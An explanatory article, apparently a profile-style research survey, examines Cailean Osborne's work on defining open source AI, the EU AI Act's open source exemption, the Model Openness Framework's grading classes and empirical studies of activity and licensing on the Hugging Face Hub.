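# Cailean Osborne on openness in AI models and the governance of open source AI

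## Osborne's career and his view of what counts as open source AI

Cailean Osborne is a social data scientist who studies open source AI, meaning AI software, models and datasets that anyone may use, inspect, change and share. He is a researcher at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects and gets most of its money from member companies. Earlier he worked on AI policy for the UK government. He studies who builds open AI technology, why companies give it away and who pays for its upkeep. His research is also relevant to a dispute among developers, campaigners and lawmakers over which models should be called "open source", a label to which the European Union has attached legal privileges.

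### Career

Osborne took a history degree at Edinburgh and a master's in the social science of the internet at Oxford, according to *Cailean Osborne*, a profile on the site of the Grand Union DTP, the training partnership that funded his doctorate. Before the doctorate he was International Policy Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. He was also a UK delegate to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, and to the Council of Europe's AI committee. He began his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2021 and spent six months of it at Peking University's laboratory for open source data. A summer internship at the Linux Foundation became a part-time job. His thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 31 March 2025.

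The Grand Union page is out of date and still lists him as a doctoral candidate. His speaker biography for the OFA Symposium, *Cailean Osborne* (November 2025), lists him as a Senior Researcher at the Linux Foundation, living in Berlin. No dated profile from 2026 is available to confirm that he still holds the Linux Foundation post.

Osborne traces his interest in the subject to about 2020. In *Cailean Osborne*, a 2024 interview published by the Open Source Initiative, he recalled his surprise that open source never came up in the government's policy discussions, although AI research depended on it. He had used scikit-learn and PyTorch, two free machine-learning libraries, as a student. The symposium biography lists him as a co-author of the UK's National AI Strategy, and he remarks in his thesis acknowledgements that open source did not make it into that strategy.

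### Why a definition made for code does not fit a model

Open source began as a term for software. An open source licence lets anyone use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, with or without changes. People in the field call these the four freedoms. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that interviewed Osborne, maintains the standard definition and approves the licences that meet it.

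An AI model has more parts than a program. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that the training process adjusts repeatedly using a large body of text, images or other data. A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data, the training code or both. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, regardless of what else the developer withholds or what the licence forbids. Openwashing is calling such a model "open source" when its licence or missing parts do not justify the name.

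The usual example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Its licence excludes companies with more than 700 million users, in effect Meta's main competitors, and prohibits a list of harmful uses. Stefano Maffulli of the OSI objected at the time that Meta had confused open source with giving some people access on some conditions.

A cleaner licence would have removed that objection, but not the harder problem of deciding what counts as a model's source. Programmers read source code to understand a program and edit it to change the program. Nobody writes a model's weights or can read them in that way. A user can alter a model by training it further (fine-tuning) without learning what the original developer fed into it. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes the difficulty as finding the "preferred form" in which people study and modify an AI system.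 That form is the source code for software, but for a model it might be the weights, the training code, the data, or all of them together. Developers also often attach the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences to weights, although these grant rights over source code. Osborne and his co-authors on the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading model releases, argue that such licences do not suit large arrays of numbers.

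Osborne proposes using more exact terms. He told the Open Source Initiative that he dislikes calling open models or open-weight models "open source AI". He would keep the phrase as an umbrella term for the overlapping communities that work on open software, open data and open models. In the thesis he defines an open model as one whose architecture (the design of the network) and weights are public under licences that permit use, study, modification and redistribution.

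Osborne does not always keep to his own definition. The introduction to the thesis gives Meta's Llama models as examples of open foundation models, but a later chapter reports complaints about Llama 2's licence that, on their face, disqualify it under that definition. The slip is small, but it shows how easily even someone who campaigns against using "open" to mean "downloadable" can do it himself.

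### The dispute over training data

Between 2022 and 2024 the OSI drafted a definition of open source AI with outside volunteers, including Osborne. There were more than 100 volunteers from 27 countries, by the OSI's count. Part of the work was to review existing models against a list of components borrowed from the Model Openness Framework. Osborne was struck by how little he could find out about models that their makers called open source. He could find the weights, a model card (a short descriptive sheet) and sometimes a technical report. He thought the reviewers' most interesting disagreement was over whether a developer must release the training data or need only document it.

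On that question he sided with compromise. The draft then on the table, version 0.0.8, asked developers who could not release their data to give sufficiently detailed information about it instead, and Osborne called this "a reasonable halfway house". He gave several reasons why a developer might be unable or unwilling to publish:

- Copyright. Companies fear lawsuits, and so do volunteers. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, faced a suit and had to remove a collection called Books3 from The Pile, its public training dataset.
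- Privacy. Data protection law limits what anyone may republish about people.
- Indigenous rights. He cited the Kōrero Kaitiakitanga licence, written to protect the interests of indigenous communities in New Zealand.
- Competition. Companies regard their data as an advantage over rivals.

The last of these is a commercial preference rather than an obstacle, and a rule about data that developers *can't* release shouldn't excuse it. Osborne listed it without making that distinction. He also said he hoped for more open datasets, and praised FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, and the dataset that volunteers built for the BigScience project, with records of where its text came from.

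The OSI's board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. In the OSI's summary, a qualifying system gives unrestricted access to its weights, the code that built and trained it, the code that assembled the dataset, and the complete training data. A developer who cannot distribute the data must instead give unrestricted access to information detailed enough to reproduce it, known as "data information". According to an article on the website All Things Open, the test that emerged from the drafting process is whether a skilled person could use this information to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available and all that third parties can supply. Osborne describes version 1.0 more loosely than the OSI does, saying that it requires only sufficiently detailed information about the datasets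 and not mentioning release as the normal case.

Critics who want the data released say that this leaves out half of what open source means. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the discussion forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), argues that the release candidate only partly protected the freedoms to use and share a system, and failed to protect the freedoms to study and modify it. Another commenter, on the forum thread for the OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), compares training data to source code. Practitioners select, filter, de-duplicate and otherwise transform the data before training, much as a programmer works on source code before compiling it, and the resulting model is equivalent to the compiled binary. The commenter argues that if data is essential for studying the system, and study is one of the four freedoms, then the definition has to require data.

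Defenders give mainly legal arguments. Patients may agree to the use of their records in building a medical model but refuse to have them published. EU copyright law permits training on copyrighted works under certain exceptions but gives no right to redistribute them. Copyright also varies between countries, and the Open Source Initiative notes that Italy claims state copyright over the statue of David. Any very large dataset will contain some protected material by accident, so if data release were compulsory, a model could lose its open source status when someone found that material. The All Things Open article adds that compulsory release would permanently limit open source AI to smaller datasets.

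These serious difficulties show that a data requirement would be hard to meet, but not that a description of the data lets anyone study the system as well as the data would. This is awkward for the OSI, which also defends data information as a way for developers who build on a model to check it for bias, copyright trouble and data poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples in a training set). A list of sources helps with copyright but is unlikely to expose a handful of planted documents. At least one family of models would meet a stricter rule, since the OSI itself points to OLMo, which the research institute AI2 trains entirely on open datasets. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about study, while the defenders have the stronger one about how many useful models would be left.

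Osborne's latest known comment on the definition, in the thesis some months after version 1.0 appeared, is less enthusiastic than his interview. He calls the data clause a compromise and says it has been attacked by safety experts, who want maximal openness to audit models, and by companies, which want to keep their "secret sauce". He warns against bending open source principles to suit commercial interests but does not say whether he thinks the clause does this. He also predicted more debate before the definition gained traction.

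He was right about that. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British body for open technology, states that the OSAID did not gain support, that the meaning of open source in AI remains unresolved, and that the vocabulary has moved from "open source" to "open-weight" models. It describes schemes that assess a model component by component, such as the Model Openness Framework, as more promising. In November 2026 the OSI began a series of meetings on the definition's future, announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The shift in vocabulary is close to what Osborne had asked for, but it happened without the settled definition he had hoped would bring it about.

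### The European exemption

Osborne's practical reason for wanting a definition was the EU's AI Act, which exempts open source models from some duties. He argued that the exemption cannot work unless people know which models are open source.

The act now has its own test for the open source exemption. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* quotes Article 53(2), which covers models released under a free and open-source licence that allows access, usage, modification and distribution, and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that lacks any of those rights does not count. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer may not monetise the model, whereas people have always been free to sell open source software.

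A developer that qualifies for the exemption does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

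The EU's test is therefore much nearer to Osborne's "open model" than to the OSI's "open source AI".

| | Osborne's "open model" | OSAID 1.0 | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public |
| Licence | Use, study, modification, redistribution | Use, study, modification, sharing | Access, use, modification, distribution, without monetisation |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Not required |
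| Training data | Not required | The data, or detailed information about it | Public summary, which non-exempt developers owe too |

A developer can publish weights under a permissive licence, keep its training code private and still claim the exemption, even though its model fails the OSAID. Osborne was right that the exemption needed a definition, but it did not have to be the OSI's. Being able to claim the exemption without meeting the OSI's higher standard probably removes one of the stronger incentives for companies to meet it.

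Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the rules. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. 高 (2026) describes this law in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and mentions no change to the open source exemption. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could still interpret the exemption differently.

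### Openness and safety

In 2024, Osborne told the Open Source Initiative that safety should be the open source AI community's top priority. He cited Linus's Law, named after Linux creator Linus Torvalds, which holds that if enough people look at the code, someone will spot each bug. Osborne argued that open models do not yet get this benefit because their makers withhold too much, and potential adopters cannot properly check a model without knowing what went into it. His solution is for developers to release more of each model's components, including the training data.

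In the thesis he makes the same point against Meta. When the company released Llama 2, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said that the "wisdom of the crowds" would make the model safer. Osborne replies that outsiders can hardly study or audit a model whose key components remain private. This is a good answer to Clegg, but it supports only the narrow claim that a developer who publishes weights should publish the rest as well. It doesn't address whether the developer should publish the weights in the first place. Osborne also offers no evidence, such as a comparison of flaws found in more and less complete releases, that the extra parts have made models safer in practice.

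The main objection, which Osborne himself raises, concerns what happens after someone finds a flaw. Drawing on work by Kapoor and colleagues (2024), he explains that a developer that has published weights can neither withdraw access to them nor monitor or moderate their use. He gives the example of Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers built on Meta's Llama for less than $600. They took their public demo down after a week because the model made things up and hosting it cost money. They could do that because the demo ran on their own service, but a developer cannot shut off weights on other people's computers. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that copies of a released model spread quickly, that removing its safeguards takes little skill or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of variants with the safeguards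 deliberately removed.

Linus's Law applies poorly to AI models. In software, finding a bug leads to a patch, and users install it because they want the program to work. A developer can also release a corrected model, but the old copies remain, and someone using one to write malware won't want the correction. Outside scrutiny should therefore help most with faults that honest users want fixed, such as bias or poisoned data, and it may help a developer avoid repeating a mistake in the next release. It can do very little to stop deliberate misuse of weights already in circulation, however many other components the developer publishes.

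A search found no statement by Osborne on whether developers should withhold dangerous models. He quotes the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 conclusion that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor ruled them out for the future, and he calls the balance between benefits and risks a critical challenge. The Centre for Future Generations is more definite in *Beyond the binary*, which argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated.

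## The Model Openness Framework: how it grades a release

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) records exactly what a developer has published, information that Osborne found hard to get for many models. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts model releases into three classes, based on which parts of the model the developer has released and under which licences.

The paper has seven authors. Matt White, the lead author, and Ibrahim Haddad were at the Linux Foundation, Arnaud Le Hors was at IBM, Xiao-Yang Yanglet Liu was at Columbia University, and Osborne was still at Oxford. Ahmed Abdelmonsef and Sachin Mathew Varghese took part through the Generative AI Commons, an open forum within LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects. The paper first appeared in March 2024 and had reached its sixth version by October. In December, LF AI & Data published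 a shorter rulebook, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), which Le Hors edited with Osborne's help. Version 1.0 appears to be the latest.

### Completeness and openness

"The Model Openness Framework" argues that the word "open" has too many meanings. Users can't tell whether a developer who calls a model open means that anyone can download it, that its licence allows any use, that the training data comes with it, or that the documentation is thorough.

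The Model Openness Framework grades a release separately on completeness and openness. Completeness measures how many of the parts produced during the model's development the developer has released. Openness depends on whether the licence on each part lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. If a lab publishes all its data and code under a licence that bans commercial use, the release is complete but not open, while publishing only the weights under a permissive licence does roughly the reverse.

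Openness is a yes-or-no matter, as it has always been for software, where a program either carries an approved licence or does not. The framework's classes rank how complete a release is once it has passed that licence test. White and colleagues warn readers not to take the classes for degrees of openness, though the name "Model Openness Framework" is rather misleading on this point.

### The three classes

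Each class includes everything in the class below it. Class III is the lowest.

| | Code | Data | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III, Open Model | Model architecture | Final weights | Technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| Class II, Open Tooling, adds | Code for training, validation and testing; inference code; evaluation code; supporting libraries and tools | Evaluation data | Nothing further |
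| Class I, Open Science, adds | Code for preparing the data | Training datasets, intermediate weights | A full research paper |
| Preferred licence | Any OSI-approved software licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | An open data licence, such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | An open content licence, such as CC-BY-4.0 |

A data card documents a dataset, as a model card documents a model. Inference code runs the finished model. Intermediate weights, or checkpoints, are copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training. Class I requires both these and the training logs. Two further components are optional: samples of the model's output in Class III and descriptive metadata in Class I.

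Class III gives people what they need to use a model, fine-tune it and build products on it. Class II lets them rerun the developer's benchmarks and see how the training worked. Class I is meant to let them audit the whole process and train a similar model.

### Why weights count as data

The Model Openness Framework treats a model's architecture as code and its weights as data. The architecture is a program that somebody wrote, so a software licence suits it. But White and colleagues argue that most permissive software licences do not mention data or address the right to modify and redistribute a model's weights. They worry that a developer could exploit this gap by waiting until many people depend on a model and then demanding royalties. They also think that data licences deal better with privacy and data rights. They advise developers to keep the architecture and weights in separate files,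 each with its own licence.

The royalty scenario is speculative. *The Model Openness Framework* calls the question "a legal gray area that remains untested". Its preferred licence for weights is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a data licence from the Linux Foundation, but it also accepts any OSI-approved software licence. Similarly, on the framework's companion website, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, an open licence of the wrong type passes with a warning, according to the site's documentation. A stricter rule would have failed the many developers who had already put Apache 2.0 on their weights.

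### From inventory to badge

White and colleagues set out seven steps for a developer who wants a grade:

1. List everything that went into making the model, with its location, version and licence.
2. Match each item to one of the framework's components. Several items may belong to the same component.
3. Check each component's licence against the accepted ones.
4. Find the highest class for which every required component is present and openly licensed.
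5. Write a file called MOF.JSON, which records the framework version, details of the release, and the licence and location of each component in a form that software can read.
6. Declare the class.
7. Collect a badge from the Model Openness Tool to display beside the model. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can file a dispute.

The tool automates much of this. For each component, it looks for a specific licence, then for one covering all components of that type, then for one covering the whole release. If it finds none, the component is not open. Developers add a finished record to the public catalogue through a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone, not just the model's maker, may propose a record or a correction.

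No central authority assigns the classes. The framework relies on developers to be honest and on the community to report those who aren't. The only penalty the paper mentions for a false claim is damage to the developer's reputation.

### An invented release

Suppose a university lab trains a language model called Heron. It publishes the architecture under Apache 2.0 and the final weights under CDLA-Permissive-2.0. It also publishes a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card, all under CC-BY-4.0. Heron then qualifies for Class III. A company can fine-tune Heron and sell the result, but it has to trust the lab's benchmark scores.

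The lab then publishes its training and testing code, its inference code, the scripts and questions it used for evaluation, and the libraries it wrote. Heron moves up to Class II, and outsiders can check the scores, but they still have only the data card for the training data. Once the lab also releases the datasets, the code used to clean them, a full research paper, and the intermediate weights with their logs, Heron reaches Class I.

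Suppose the lab had done all this but had released the final weights under a licence that forbids medical use. Those weights would not be open, and every class requires open final weights, so Heron would have no class, even though the data, code and paper were all public under open licences. If the restriction applied only to the intermediate weights, Heron would lose Class I but still qualify for Class II, which does not require them.

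A missing document can lower a grade just as much. If the lab forgot the data card, and the model card did not contain the same information, Heron would fail even Class III. A lab could in principle publish its entire training set and get no grade because it had not published a summary of it.

### GPT-J, BLOOM and the graded scales

White and colleagues contrast two language models from grassroots projects, GPT-J and BLOOM. They count GPT-J as open because EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0, though they do not say which class it would earn. The BigScience project released BLOOM under an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts what people may do with the model. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available", a software term for code that anyone can see but whose use is restricted.

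Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) instead places releases on a scale by how much access outsiders get. According to White and colleagues, it counts both GPT-J and BLOOM as open. This classification is more useful to a researcher who wants to examine BLOOM for bias, since the licence hardly restricts that work. A company planning a product needs to know about the licence's restrictions before it starts, and the MOF draws attention to them.

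A drawback of the MOF's strictness is that BLOOM gets no class, the same result as Meta's Llama 2, even though the BigScience volunteers documented where their training text came from and Meta kept key components private. The badge doesn't show such differences, but the Model Openness Tool partly makes up for this with a page for each model that shows which components have valid licences, which have invalid ones and which the developer never released.

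The European Open Source AI Index, last updated on 27 August 2026, is closer to Solaiman's view. It places Meta's Llama 3.3 and OLMo at opposite ends of its scale, although both developers advertise their models as open source. The index assesses each model's base model data, weights, training code, datasheet, licence and other elements separately, so a restrictive licence lowers a model's score without reducing it to zero. BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, appears third in the index's list of models, just above OLMo, although the list has no stated sort order.

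Another rating, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), adds up points for the weights, the training data and the methodology, considering both access and licensing. No model had full marks when the firm launched the rating in December 2025.

White and colleagues considered a calculated index but preferred classes, because developers can see from a class which parts to release next. A company also can't tell from a total score whether it may use the model. But an index better separates a developer who withholds one thing from one who withholds nearly everything, which is the distinction people usually want to draw when they accuse someone of openwashing. On 2 June 2026 the G7's digital ministers rejected a simple division of AI into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. The MOF's three classes fit that position well enough, but its licence test does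 not.

### Weaknesses

The most obvious problem is that developers can grade their own releases, and they benefit from a good grade. Outsiders can easily check a licence, but it is much harder for them to verify that a dataset is complete or that a lab has not left out a fine-tuning script.

LF AI & Data announced the first Class I award for Aquila-VL-2B, a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI that handles both images and text. BAAI released the multimodal data it used to train the model, but it took the language component from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B. So far as is publicly known, Alibaba has never released Qwen's pre-training data. The MOF's definition of the datasets component includes pre-training data. If Class I requires all the data that shaped the final weights, Aquila-VL-2B should not have qualified. If it requires only the data that the latest developer added, it allows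 much less than the "end to end analysis and auditing" described in the specification.

The framework also checks that a component exists without assessing its quality. *MOT*, a slide deck about the tool (Le Hors, 2026), defines completeness as thorough and usable documentation of every component. But the tool checks only whether a component is included and under what licence, so a two-line data card could satisfy it.

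The framework doesn't assess safety, bias, security, privacy or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). White and colleagues say that other methods deal with these better, which is reasonable for a scheme about licences and files. But the MOF does penalise developers who forbid harmful uses in their licences as a safety precaution, because any such clause disqualifies a model. A medical model whose licence forbade its use in weapons would therefore have no class, even though a model built for writing malware could be Class I.

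The paper is also inconsistent about the number of components. It usually gives 17, but its instructions for developers give 16, as does the launch post, LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*. The difference arises because the list of classes counts final and intermediate weights separately, while the licence table counts them once. Le Hors's slides also give 17, but they list the weights once and add the configuration file. These different counts are harmless. The specification is also inconsistent about the configuration file, which it makes mandatory in one place and recommends in another, though an appendix explains that its editors meant to recommend it.

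The contradiction over training data matters more. The paper's description of Class I accepts datasets under any licence or none, but its limitations section says that the MOF "requires data to be open using an open license". The specification keeps the permissive rule, so a Class I model may be trained on data that people can inspect but have no right to reuse. This is probably the only workable choice, given how much training text is under copyright. But it fits poorly with the paper's instruction to leave any component without an open licence out of the MOF.JSON file, because a developer who followed both rules would omit one of the components that had earned the model its class.

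### Uptake

The Open Source Initiative turned the component list it had borrowed into a checklist. The version for draft 0.0.9 of its definition, *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*, requires the architecture, the weights, the supporting libraries, and the code for data preparation, training and inference. The datasets, a research paper, a technical report or a data card each satisfy the data requirement. Model cards and evaluation results are optional.

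The Open Source Initiative's requirements do not correspond to a threshold on the MOF's range of classes, although the OSI describes them that way. A Class II release can fail the OSI's checklist because it lacks the code for preparing data, and a release without a model card can pass the checklist but earn no MOF class. The OSI called the checklist a learning tool and "not an operating manual", so it should not be used to convert one grade into the other.

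In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, listed *The Model Openness Framework*. The listing does not include a track, so it is unclear whether the paper appeared in the main programme.

It is harder to judge how widely the tool is used. LF AI & Data launched a beta version at a conference in Paris in 2024. Le Hors was still demonstrating the tool in May 2026, and its documentation still carries a warning about experimental features. Neither the documentation nor his slides give the number of models in the catalogue. Someone opened a pull request on Hugging Face to add a Class I badge for EleutherAI's Pythia-1b, but EleutherAI appears not to have merged it.

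The framework's most visible effect may be a new licence. In *For Approval*, written on behalf of the Linux Foundation, Dolan (2026) recalls that academics who wanted to follow the MOF struggled to work out which licence to use for each part of a release, and asked for one that would cover everything. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation produced it in 2025 as OpenMDW, short for "Open Model, Data and Weights".

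The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of the licence on 28 May 2026. It lets people do as they like with the model and everything supplied with it, under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, as long as they pass on the licence and any notices. It places no conditions on the model's outputs. Anyone who sues over the materials for patent or copyright infringement loses all rights under the licence, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them.

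NVIDIA immediately adopted the OpenMDW licence for future releases in four model families. By the end of August, the licence's website listed 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers, including 30 groups from NVIDIA, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). These figures measure how widely the licence has spread but give little indication of how complete the releases are, since a developer can apply OpenMDW to a set of weights and release nothing else.

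Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI for approval on 13 August 2026. The lawyer Pamela Chestek objected in *For Approval* that a licensor could end the licence at whim and that a user might lose an entire business as a result. She said she would not tell a user that it was an acceptable open source licence. The application was still pending that month, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*, and no later decision is known.

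LF AI & Data presents OpenMDW as a way to avoid the difficulty of matching a different licence to each component, but the MOF specification requires an OSI-approved licence for code. Its table of recommendations allows "some flexibility" for equivalent licences, but its rules for each code component do not. Read literally, those rules mean that a model released entirely under OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's own licence, cannot qualify for any MOF class, at least until the OSI approves the licence.

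## Who builds and uses open models: the Hugging Face study and the economic report

The Model Openness Framework grades what a developer has released but doesn't measure whether anyone uses it. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examines who builds and uses open models by analysing activity on the Hugging Face Hub, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. It uses public records, collected in October 2023, for 348,181 models, 65,761 datasets and 156,642 spaces, which are small web apps that let visitors try a model.

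Every model on the Hub has its own repository, a store of files with a history of changes. Developers call each saved change a commit. Osborne and colleagues measured three things:

- Activity in each repository, including likes, downloads, discussions, commits and the number of people involved.
- Collaboration between developers. They linked two people if both had made commits to the same model, which produced a network of about 100,000 developers.
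- The use of models in spaces, as a sign of which models people build applications with.

### Downloads

Activity was extremely uneven. The Hub showed no downloads for 71% of models, while 1% of models had 99% of all downloads. Most models had no likes (91%), no discussions (84%) and only one contributor (87%). BLOOM had the most contributors, with 18.

Osborne and colleagues tell policymakers that 71% of models on the Hub "have not been downloaded once". But the Hub's download counter covers only the past 30 days, as they note among their study's limitations, so they knew only that it had recorded no downloads of these models in that period. Interest in a model fades quickly. In its Spring 2026 report on the Hub, Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks, so a model that was popular in the spring of 2023 could easily have looked unused by October.

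Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. A company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while an automated software test may download the same model many times a day. Osborne and colleagues found that the number of spaces using a model correlated only weakly with its downloads (0.29) and more strongly with its likes (0.66).

Downloads do seem to be concentrated in a small share of models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, gives nearly the same result almost three years later, with 1.5% of models accounting for 99.2% of downloads.

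Only 86 models had more than a million downloads, so Osborne and colleagues think the number of widely used models is small enough for regulators to govern. This makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bias in a popular model. It applies much less to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to write malware needs to download a suitable model only once, even if few others use it.

### Licences

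About 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no licence. Osborne and colleagues compare this with GitHub, where about half of repositories have no standard licence. They suggest that developers may be unsure whether or how to license a model, and recommend that Hugging Face offer guides and a drop-down menu of licences.

Among models with a licence, 37% used Apache 2.0 and 17% used MIT, both permissive. Another 24% used one of two restrictive OpenRAIL licences. Only about a fifth of all models on the Hub carried Apache 2.0 or MIT. The two-thirds without a licence would fail the Model Openness Framework's licence test.

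Permissively licensed models were the most active on every measure, followed by models with restrictive licences and then by models with none. Osborne and colleagues conclude that the choice of licence "significantly impacts" activity, but their data can't show that. A lab that expects people to use its model is probably more likely to add a licence than a student uploading a homework exercise, so the licence may just be a sign of a serious release. The differences were statistically significant, but with nearly 340,000 repositories even trivial differences would be. Comparing the same models before and after a change of licence would be more informative.

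### Collaboration

Osborne and colleagues found that 89% of developers had never committed to a model that anyone else had worked on. The remaining 10,524 had a median of two links, though the best-connected developer had 3,140.

Osborne and colleagues describe this network as having a dense core of prolific developers and a loose periphery. To find the core, they repeatedly removed the developers with the fewest links until everyone left was linked to everyone else. They also report that collaboration is highly reciprocal, which they take as evidence of mutual relationships between developers.

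Both results depend heavily on how Osborne and colleagues defined the links between developers. If 15 people commit to one model, the method links each of them to the other 14, even if they have never exchanged a message. A single busy repository could therefore produce a tightly connected core. The links are also reciprocal almost by definition, because if one developer has worked on the same model as another, the reverse is also true. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that two people can commit to a repository without interacting, and suggest that later studies look at who edits the same file, but they do not mention that this problem also undermines their finding about reciprocity.

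The 89% figure probably overstates how isolated developers are. People who improve a program on GitHub often offer the change back to the original project, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model on the Hub usually uploads the result as a new repository. If nobody else commits to that repository, its owner counts as working alone, even if hundreds of people at Meta or Google helped make the original model.

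### How far companies dominate

Three models each appeared in more than 1,000 spaces: the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 (1,747), the anime tool anime-seg (1,162), and OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 (1,002). At least half of the models used in spaces appeared in only one.

Osborne and colleagues then looked at who made the 100 most used models. Meta made eight, Google seven, Stability AI five, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Fudan University four each. The researchers conclude that "a few organisations possess majority influence in this ecosystem".

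This overstates the result. The six organisations, one of which is a university, made 32 of the top 100 models. The two most used models came from outside the six. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was on the company Runway's account, and anime-seg was on the account of a user called skytnt. The ranking also changes when Osborne and colleagues count which models appear together in the same spaces. EleutherAI, a grassroots group, then comes first with 15 of the top 100, ahead of Meta with 12 and BigScience with nine.

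The study shows convincingly that a few models get most of the use, but less convincingly that a few companies make those models. It could underestimate the companies' role, since a fine-tuned copy of a Meta model counts as the work of whoever uploaded it. Spaces are mostly demonstrations, and a bank that runs a model on its own servers doesn't appear in the data.

### The Hub in 2026

The number of models on the Hub has grown more than eightfold since the study. The Hub now has over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million spaces, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report.

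The leading developers have changed too. According to Hugging Face's Spring report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. Companies' share of development fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025. Over the same period, unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%.

Many of these independent developers upload company models that they have adapted or compressed to run on cheaper hardware, so companies look much weaker in statistics that credit the uploader than in statistics that credit the original developer. The Spring report counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 凤凰网 gives over 170,000 by the autumn. 华尔街见闻 reports that even among American open models with more than 100 billion parameters, most of those released between January and July 2026 were adaptations or conversions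 of Chinese models.

Download figures also provide little information about the large models that feature in most policy debates. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face says automated systems inflate the figures for small models.

Even Hugging Face's own reports give different figures for the share of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The Spring edition puts it at about half, and the Summer edition at 85.6%. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, and the Hub gained only about half a million models between January and July, too few to explain the increase, so the two reports must have used different counting methods.

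### Why outsiders rarely improve models

Osborne and colleagues argue that activity on the Hub resembles activity in open source software, because in both a small minority of projects gets most of the attention. Ye and Zhou (2026) tested this resemblance more directly in *From OSS to Open Source AI* by comparing 1.43 million software repositories on GitHub with 1.44 million model repositories on the Hub.

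| | Software on GitHub | Models on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Mean commits per repository | 1,464 | 10.7 |
| Median commits per repository | 24 | 2 |
| Mean issues or discussions per repository | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| Mean number of fellow committers per developer, 10,000 most popular projects | 422 | 7 |
| Most common subject of discussion | Bug reports (43%) | Problems using the model (40%) |

Ye and Zhou emphasise that the averages differ by a factor of more than 100, which probably exaggerates the gap. Their GitHub sample has a median of 16 stars (GitHub's version of likes), while most GitHub projects get few or none, so it seems to favour popular software. The median number of commits differs by a factor of 12, which is still large.

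They found that, for models published by organisations, 79.6% of the people making commits belonged to the organisation, 19.4% were Hugging Face staff, and about 1% were outsiders. By contrast, earlier research by Dias and colleagues found that outsiders made 56.7% of commits to company-owned open source software. Outsiders did, however, make up about 91% of the people discussing the models. The large share of Hugging Face staff among committers suggests that some of the best-connected developers in Osborne's network may have been employees tidying up other people's repositories.

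Ye and Zhou interviewed ten practitioners about the reasons. The practitioners said that nobody can review a change to a model's weights line by line, as they would a change to code, and that a project can't assign different layers of a network to different teams of volunteers. Companies often keep their training data private, and few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model to test an improvement. One interviewee's company had spent more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it on computing.

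These findings weaken Osborne's comparison with software. His paper notes that lopsided distributions are common across the internet, so finding one on both GitHub and the Hub is weak evidence that people work similarly on the two sites. Developers can publish a model's weights under a fully open licence and still get almost no outside help improving them.

### Collaboration beyond the Hub

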